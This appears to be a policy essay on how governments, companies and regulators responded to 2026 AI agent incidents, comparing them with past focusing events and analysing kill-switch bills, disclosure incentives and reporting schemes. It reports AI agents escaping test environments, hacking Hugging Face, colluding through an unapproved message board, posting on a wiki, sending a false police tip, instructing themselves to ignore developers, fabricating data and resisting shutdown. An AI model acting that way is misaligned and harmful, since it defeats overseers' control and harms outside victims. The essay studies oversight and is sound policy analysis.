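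But according to Downs, the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually survive after the public loses interest, and problems that have been through the cycle get more attention afterwards than those that never have. A few months of concern could therefore matter for decades if they leave behind an institution with a budget and legal powers, which is much harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge.

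### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19

Three Mile Island changed American nuclear safety quickly. A presidential commission reported seven months after the accident of March 1979. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. In August 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued new emergency planning rules for the area within about ten miles of each plant. The regulator was four years old when the accident happened and could order changes without waiting for a new law. Birkland found that the accident had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised. No treaty followed, since very little radiation had escaped and Americans could fix the main failures at home.

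Chernobyl led to treaties unusually quickly. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. Negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines on both subjects that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985, and the Soviet Union was already a member of the agency. But both conventions deal with what happens after an accident. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants, the policy closest to the cause, until 1994.

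The ozone hole is the most encouraging case and the one people most often simplify. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months later. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which initially required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

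The talks were therefore under way before the warning arrived, so the ozone hole doesn't fully explain the agreement. DuPont, the biggest American producer, had also said that it could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them. Governments signed before the cause was certain, while research flights were still gathering the measurements that tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs. The Montreal Protocol is also a counterexample to the last step of the hopeful argument, because it was too weak at first and came to match the danger later.

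COVID-19 had far more victims than the other three and a slower effect on international law. The World Health Organization's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, about two years after the outbreak began, and adopted it in May 2025. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and negotiators postponed the details of sharing dangerous pathogens. Vaccines came much faster. American regulators authorised one in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Research on related coronaviruses had given its developers a head start.

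*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the pandemic a massive global focusing event, accompanied by a flood of misinformation and political polarisation. Yudkowsky and Soares are most struck that even a possible laboratory leak did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They acknowledge, however, that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work.

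In all four cases the fastest response relied on something that already existed: a regulator with the necessary powers, a set of guidelines, a framework convention or a line of vaccine research. Four cases cannot prove that preparation sped up the response. Governments may prepare most for the problems they already care about, and would respond quickly to those anyway. People also study these cases because they are famous, and seldom include near misses like Davis-Besse. Chernobyl and COVID-19 were themselves catastrophes, and they show how badly the later steps can go even when nobody can deny the harm, which is discouraging for anyone relying on a milder event to prompt action.

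### Preparing a response in advance

Elmore, Yudkowsky and Soares all reject waiting for a warning shot. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it callous to hope for a disaster and mistaken to expect one to take the place of campaigning. In Elmore's model, a warning shot works only if people already know that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Elmore's own example of a warning shot is ChatGPT, which did no harm. Elmore had studied the arguments about whether machines could master language and, after seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, left a job in another field and started the group within months.

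Elmore wants campaigners to teach a general outlook, that society should pause and investigate whatever looks dangerous, because the public may mistake specific scenarios for predictions. Others think campaigners should also agree on specific responses in advance. They argue that an ambiguous incident could push governments towards either good or bad policy, and that a modest amount of preparation might determine which. Deciding early also makes it harder for people to change their standards once they know whose model was responsible. However, people with a plan ready may be tempted to exaggerate the next incident to use it.

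Regulators and test engineers need something more definite than the general outlook that may be enough for a voter. For example, a law could require a company to stop any test or training run in which agents communicate through an unapproved channel, and to have outsiders review the run before it restarts. That rule would have applied at OpenAI in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and nobody would have had to decide first whether it was a warning shot.

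## What governments and companies did after the 2026 incidents

Congress had passed no such rule by early December 2026. Governments and companies responded mostly with statements, voluntary commitments and proposed laws. The table lists the main responses in order.

| Date (2026) | Response | Kind | Content and latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act | Proposed laws | Neither has passed; one sponsor has rewritten FRONTIER |
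| 27 July | Open Secure AI Alliance | Voluntary commitment | More than 40 organisations pledged to share open security tools |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement | More than 1,300 AI company employees have asked for the means to slow AI development |
| July to October | OpenAI's pauses | Voluntary action | The September pause ended on 1 October |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December |
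| 30 November | Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Statement | Britain will seek agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 |
| 2 and 3 December | SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed laws | One is a discussion draft, the other a new Senate bill |
| December | European Commission investigations | Use of a binding law | Planned, according to press reports |

Timing is weak evidence that an incident led to a particular measure. Politicians often have a measure ready and cite whatever is in the news to justify it. In 2026, besides the incidents, they could cite powerful new models, data centres, job losses and an approaching election.

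### Two House bills that were already written

According to Klonick, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's announcement. They introduced it on 23 July. The bill would require the largest AI developers to keep a working way to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill and also cites the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models.

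The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported an intruder and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Moran had also introduced a bill in June on reporting AI incidents. The attack can't have given the two men the idea, though it gave them a vivid argument and a bigger audience.

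Work on the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the same day, also began before the attack. The bill would require large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version on 4 June. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks from that draft to the bill, which is fast for Congress. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape from OpenAI's test environment "just this week". The news may have hurried the sponsors, but they would probably have introduced a bill that summer anyway.

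Washington's attitude had started to change months earlier. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the shift from April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and notes that Trump administration officials had until then dismissed national security worries about AI. In June, as Klonick recounts, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The export controls were the toughest action the American government took against an AI company that summer, and they came before the Hugging Face attack was known.

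The attack did not lead to a quick vote either. Lieu said on 6 August that continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the kill switch bill that year. Six weeks later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Pauses, a petition and an alliance

OpenAI's pauses have the most direct link to the incidents. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack led the company to pause some work on its most advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

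No law required these pauses, so OpenAI could decide when to end them. The September pause began less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios says people were calling a "generational leap".

"Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after OpenAI's announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they wanted a government involved because all the labs might be safer if they slowed down together, but any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

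The petition, reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a reason other than the Hugging Face attack. It warns that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the petition. The bill would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Listing it among the results of the attack probably overstates the attack's influence.

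Platformer concluded that the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched, was mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while regulators considered limiting them. An argument over open models was already under way. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers accused of training their models on the outputs of American ones. The alliance did have a grievance from the attack, because closed American models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

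Anthropic, which publicly supports regulation, also lobbied. In October *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model.

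### From "hoax" to an accord

On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September, after a White House lunch, he announced an agreement with the heads of AI companies, who promised outside safety assessments of their models and stricter internal controls. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg article, describes this as the industry agreeing to police itself in place of new federal rules.

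On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters, the six companies concerned are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January. Auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist. The accord is voluntary, so missing the December deadline would be embarrassing but not illegal.

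Trump's tone changed more than his policy. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The incidents probably contributed to the accord. According to the Bloomberg article, security breaches, including the Hugging Face attack, had increased the pressure on Trump's hands-off approach, and OpenAI had disclosed more agent activity only four days before the lunch. But the midterm elections were five weeks away, voters were angry about data centres and electricity prices, and many candidates in both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI. An agreement that promised safety without slowing construction suited Trump for all of these reasons, so it is hard to say how much the incidents mattered.

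### What changed in Congress between July and December

Several senators gave the incidents as a reason to act. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. He also cited executives' warnings and Congress's failure to regulate social media. His MONITOR Act, which followed on 3 December, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

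The House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, were even more explicit. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies’ systems". Her colleague Don Beyer cites "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings.

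Changes to the FRONTIER bill are better evidence of a shift than stated reasons. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered, such as audits and incident reporting. As late as mid-September, a Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that by December, neither Trahan's revised FRONTIER nor the two newer bills overrode stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

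Even here, the midterms offer a strong alternative explanation to the incidents. The Democrats won in November, and Obernolte, the Republican who had co-led the original FRONTIER, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, so Trahan may simply have had less need to compromise. The later bills also address a danger that the attack did not involve. SAFE AI would let federal officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which is much closer to the concerns of "Pacing the Frontier" than to the attack.

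None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. SAFE AI had one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Brussels, Berlin and London

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The incidents may have prompted the investigations, but the Commission's powers come from the EU's AI Act, which was already in force. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the authority on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

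An institution that already had legal powers could start work without waiting for a legislature, as the American nuclear regulator did after Three Mile Island. It may still fail, because most of the known break-ins began in training or testing, and *The Next Web* reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers internal tests.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, treated the attack as a reason for Europe to become self-sufficient in AI. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports his concern that Europeans know little about what American models can do and could lose access to them at short notice. The concern about losing access has more to do with the June export controls than with what OpenAI's agents did.

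Soon after the attack, more than 125 British lawmakers supported a ControlAI campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to The Next Web. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not call for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI until 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office said the proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, so his call is linked to the summer's break-ins mostly by timing and a shared theme. He also put agreement on international principles ahead of a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

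### Does talk of rogue AI lead to kill switches?

Klonick thought OpenAI's flattering account of the escape would push lawmakers towards the wrong kind of law. People who accept that account will see the machine's power as the problem and an off switch as the obvious remedy.

She argues that the incident revealed a company that had disabled its own safeguards, built poor containment and exposed an outsider to harm. The company had no external oversight, no duty to disclose and no clear liability, and a kill switch would fix none of these problems. Most existing and proposed rules also ignore companies' internal use of models, which is where the escape happened. Bad rules are hard to remove once people have adapted to them, as with cookie notices on websites. She wants Congress to require incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for tests and liability for harm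 to others.

Klonick's argument is least convincing where it links the frame to the remedy. Lieu did say that "powerful AI systems can go rogue", but his bill was written before OpenAI had told anyone its story. Klonick could reply that people feared rogue machines long before July. That would defend the premise, but it would also make OpenAI's choice of words much less important.

Some people who accepted the frightening account of the incidents called for stricter regulation. On 16 September, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the Senate that the summer's incidents showed "plausibly existential" risks, and asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards. Two weeks later, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports, the Republican senator Josh Hawley used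 a hearing to promote a bill that would make companies liable for their agents' attacks. People seem able to use "rogue AI" to argue for almost any remedy they already wanted.

The bills mix the two approaches. The table compares the kill switch text of 13 July, the original FRONTIER Act, and SAFE AI. The description of the FRONTIER Act comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and that of SAFE AI comes from its sponsors and from Hashim and colleagues.

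| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power to stop a model** | Yes, after a "covered incident" | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, with power to block a release |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| **Outside checks** | Only on whether a company obeyed an order | Yearly audits, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers | Government evaluators inside companies |
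| **Liability to victims** | None; the government can fine companies | None in the summary; the government can fine companies | Yes, for a model's unintended actions |
| **Internal use** | Excludes incidents during structured testing | Covered | Models tested before internal use |

Klonick's complaint about internal use is therefore wrong about FRONTIER, which was introduced six days before her article appeared, but it is right about the kill switch bill, where the problem is more serious than she suggests. The bill defines both a covered incident and a "loss-of-control scenario" as things that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu could argue that the break-in happened outside the test because Hugging Face was never part of it. OpenAI could answer that its agents were in a structured test the whole time. If OpenAI were right, the bill would not have required it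 to report the attack, even though Lieu's office cited the attack to promote the bill.

The claim that liability is unclear is also open to dispute. The Next Web quotes a lawyer, Ilia Kolochenko, who expects the operator of an AI system to be fully liable under existing law. Hugging Face has not sued, so no court has tested his view in this case.

Her warning about getting stuck with the wrong rules fits SAFE AI better than its comprehensive list of measures suggests. Hashim and colleagues point out that the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government would mainly gain something like a kill switch.

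### Shutdown powers whatever the cause

People can support the kill switch bill without believing that OpenAI's models were unstoppable. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in Lieu's press release that no law guarantees that a company can shut down a system that malfunctions, causes serious harm or escapes human control. A malfunction can come from ordinary carelessness. If an agent is attacking a hospital, somebody has to stop it before anyone knows whether its developer was negligent.

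This is a good reply to the claim that shutdown powers only make sense if machines are about to go rogue, but it doesn't show that such powers would have helped in July. OpenAI could have stopped its tests but saw no need to, and it didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so no official could have known either. Under the bill's 15-day limit, OpenAI's report would not have been due until early August. An emergency order could not have interrupted the attack, though it could usefully have kept the models switched off while investigators worked out what had gone wrong.

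Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that clever models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and says models have already been caught trying all three. Shutdown systems are still worth having, but this risk is a reason to test them before an emergency. OpenAI reported in November that it had built a central system able to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Without access to the company, outsiders cannot check whether this system would work against a model trying to avoid it, so even a kill switch needs the kind of auditor Klonick wants.

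Her example of export controls also supports the opposing argument. She cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that those controls already give the government a de facto kill switch, though one with serious due-process problems. The July version of FRONTIER would have required the commerce secretary to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before issuing a final order. The order would have expired after 90 days without a new finding, and the developer could have challenged it in court. FRONTIER would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict an advanced model on those grounds. Such a law could be an improvement for a company that had already lost its models to an export rule.

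## How public reaction changes what gets reported

Officials can only use a shutdown power on incidents they know about, and the company running the agents often knows first. When a company finds an agent incident that nobody else has noticed, it can publish an account or keep quiet. Public reaction to earlier reports affects which choice looks less damaging to the company, and so influences whether anyone outside it learns of the incident.

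### The cost of publishing and the cost of being caught

Let C be the cost of publishing now, in lost sales, legal bills and staff time, minus any credit the company gets for honesty. Let p be the chance that the story would come out anyway, and L the total cost to the company if it did, including the extra damage from having hidden it. A company that cared only about money would publish when

C < p × L

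Suppose publishing an incident would cost a company $10 million and being caught hiding it would cost $40 million. If the chance of being caught is 10%, silence costs $4 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. If the chance is 50%, silence costs $20 million, so it publishes. The break-even chance is the cost of publishing divided by the cost of being caught (C/L), which is 25% here. The table uses invented figures to show how different public reactions change the break-even chance.

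| Reaction | Cost of publishing (C) | Cost of being caught (L) | Company publishes if the chance of being caught is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10m | $40m | 25% |
| Ridicule: readers call an honest report advertising | $14m | $40m | 35% |
| Alarm: any incident leads to calls for a ban | $20m | $50m | 40% |
| Lawsuits: victims win $20m however the story comes out | $30m | $60m | 50% |
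| Penalty: a $20m fine for concealment only | $10m | $60m | 17% |
| Praise: customers reward candour | $6m | $40m | 15% |

The lawsuits add the same $20 million to both costs, but they make silence more attractive because the company is certain to pay if it publishes and may never pay if it doesn't. Lawmakers who want liability without this side effect can add a penalty for concealment or make it more likely to be discovered. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, likewise treat the certainty and severity of penalties as separate matters in designing a law. OpenAI faced real legal risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 15 states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating.

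Alarm also raises p, because more people go looking for incidents. If it raised p from 20% to 45%, a company that would have kept quiet before the alarm would now publish, even though publishing had become more damaging. Ridicule probably lowers p, since few people investigate something they think is a publicity stunt.

Real companies don't calculate this neatly. Some staff want to publish because they think it's right, and nobody knows p. The formula also applies only to incidents the company has found. A company that never searches its records has nothing to disclose, so a harsh enough reaction to disclosures could discourage searching as well as publishing.

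### What companies disclosed after July, and how fast

Companies disclosed incidents fastest when a victim had already complained. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. Anthropic faced less risk of exposure, because the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. It identified its three break-ins, the earliest from April, on 24 July. It still began notifying the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July.

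Publishing after OpenAI was less risky to Anthropic's reputation, because OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity and Anthropic could end its report by listing how its own incidents differed.

Disclosure was much slower when nobody outside had complained, as with the German wiki. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that outside researchers found the agents' posts on the wiki by searching the open web. OpenAI explained that it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident but the wiki as another example of misalignment, similar to ones it had already shared. The distinction is real, but it means a company may treat thousands of unauthorised posts on somebody else's website as a research finding, with no deadline for telling anyone.

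The reaction was angry. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) issued OpenAI a "final warning" and argued that labs could no longer be left to decide whether to disclose such events. On 16 September, twelve days after the researchers published, OpenAI released six more incident reports and a disclosure policy. The earliest incident dated from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe one unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. Another model searched for leaked passwords to online services and made up earnings data when it couldn't get the figures it was looking for.

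Criticism probably sped this up, though OpenAI was also under pressure from Congress. Under the new policy, any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, get longer. Victims may need that time to fix their systems before attackers read about the weakness, but the incidents that matter most to outsiders therefore have no firm deadline.

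### The complaint from Philadelphia

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" Claude's false murder tip unacceptable. According to the dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, 9 more to tell the police and another 2 to make it public. Under a rule requiring companies to report such incidents within a week of finding them, the police would have learned of the tip two days sooner.

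The complaint was fair, but the company had admitted to something the police would probably never have traced. Another company could conclude that it should monitor its agents better, or that it should avoid reviewing old records. Either would reduce the risk of similar criticism, but only better monitoring would make anyone safer.

### Why the most open company can look the most dangerous

Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year. One searches thoroughly, finds 16 and publishes them all. The other finds 8 and publishes 2. A reader who judged them by the number of published incidents would think the first company was eight times as dangerous as the second.

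Anthropic took this risk in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it volunteered that it had accidentally trained on some models' chains of thought. It tries to avoid this because it may teach models to hide their reasoning. It had also flagged problems in over 10% of its training environments during a month-long freeze in the spring. A competitor with worse environments that hadn't done such a review would have had no flagged problems to disclose.

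But a long list of incidents isn't proof of candour either. OpenAI's list was long partly because outsiders kept adding to it.

Publishing the number of runs a company searched would help a little. Anthropic's three break-ins came from 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while the AI Security Institute found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122. Readers can't use these rates to rank the two organisations, because their tests differed and the institute counted milder actions. Comparing companies would require them all to count the same things.

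### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can expose incidents that leave no trace outside a company. OpenAI staff had already talked to reporters about the wiki. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight groups a week later, the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling information.

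According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, which the company called a breach of trust. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

Korbak says the reason given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies to keep it possible to monitor advanced AI, and the letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

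Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something the company's policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, outsiders would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

The dismissals could discourage reporting no matter which side is right. The letter says that former colleagues have become afraid to speak and work as they used to. The claim comes from people in a dispute with the company, but it's plausible because staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves. If so, p in the inequality falls. OpenAI's September policy lets employees appeal to senior leadership if they think the company should disclose an incident, so the company still makes the final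 decision.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some safety staff from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. METR, an outside evaluator, is not among these recipients, so employees whose work includes talking to outside evaluators may have less protection when they do so than when they report to the government.

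### Ways to rely less on the company's word

| Arrangement | Who learns what, and when | Does it cover models used only inside a company? | Mistaken belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state learns of the gravest incidents within 15 days of discovery; the public gets anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Yes | That no news means no incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state learns of similar incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Yes, in terms close to California's | The same |
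| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU and national authorities learn of serious incidents within days of the company becoming aware | Disputed | The same |
| Confidential reporting | A neutral body learns of near misses from staff; the industry gets anonymised lessons | It could | That an accident was a fluke |
| Independent investigation | Investigators see the evidence; the public gets their findings, often months later | It could | That the company's account of the cause is complete, or that it is a hoax |
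| Release of agent records | Anyone can read what the agents did, after redaction | Yes, if the company releases them | That a summary exaggerates or excuses the agents' behaviour |

### Mandatory reporting

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher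 risk of catastrophe.

Only the part of SB 53 about deception could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could argue that escaping from a sandbox doesn't deceive anyone. The German wiki and the false murder tip almost certainly fall outside the law. SB 53 does address internal use more directly than most AI laws, since it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

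New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law, with a shorter deadline.

The EU's rules have been in force longer. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines, which The Next Web gives as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the code, which weakens its claim in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. But the wiki fits neither category well, so OpenAI had found a real gap. The dispute over the Act's research exemption also makes it unclear whether companies must report incidents from internal tests.

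These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't make detection faster. They can give a company a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law also requires monitoring.

Compulsory reporting could ease the suspicion that companies publish only when it suits them, because they wouldn't choose when to report. Under present laws, though, the reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public-records law, so the public can't use the state's files to check what OpenAI reported in July. Officials may therefore be better informed without the public becoming any less suspicious.

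Evidence from data breach laws suggests that making companies notify the people affected can help modestly. In 2011 Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found that such laws in American states reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average.

Compulsory reporting can also produce too many reports. The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that when governments fine banks for failing to report suspicious transactions, the banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything, which makes the important cases harder to find. OpenAI's voluntary policy could have a similar effect on readers, since it favours publishing even when nobody is sure that an incident matters. A severity scale would help, such as the seven-level scale nuclear regulators have used since 1990 to distinguish minor faults from disasters such as Chernobyl. Without one, an agent that uploads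 a file without asking can seem as serious as an agent that breaks into a company.

### Confidential reporting, as in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

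The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a scheme for reporting near misses. In 1976 it had NASA take over collecting the reports, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names and publishes the lessons. If somebody breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so an AI version wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, though it might have covered the events leading up to it. When an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, one of its members could have told a neutral body, which could have warned other labs while the agents were still only exchanging notes.

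Such reports come from individuals, so a company's fear of ridicule or lawsuits matters less. They would also show how often agents nearly cause harm, which is hard to judge from the few cases that become news. Aviation also inspired the AI Incident Database. Its editors began asking companies for their own accounts of incidents, but Richards and colleagues note that only 5.8% of new incidents after that had one.

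Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so anyone in the field would recognize OpenAI from a report about a thousand agents sharing a message board.

Confidential reporting can also allow a danger to continue. In 2007 Southwest Airlines admitted, through a different FAA scheme for voluntary disclosures by airlines, that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the planes keep flying before all the checks were done. Inspectors later found cracks in six of them, and the public learned of the case in 2008 after two FAA inspectors took it to Congress. An AI scheme would need a rule requiring someone to act on urgent reports, and an authority able to check that they had.

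### Outside investigators and the agents' own records

METR could investigate only on terms that OpenAI accepted, and Mowshowitz complains that these excluded the wiki. A permanent public investigator could follow the evidence without a company's permission. America's National Transportation Safety Board can demand records, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about an accident as evidence in a damages suit, so companies risk less by cooperating.

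After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the board's investigators published detailed findings. Richards and colleagues point out that a researcher, Carl Macrae, later identified 24 sources of risk from the published reports on the crash, and that most incidents in the AI database have had no comparable investigation.

Public investigations often take a year or more, and by then AI companies may have replaced the model involved several times. An AI board could publish early findings within weeks, but it would have to hire people who understand these systems, many of whom work for the companies it would investigate.

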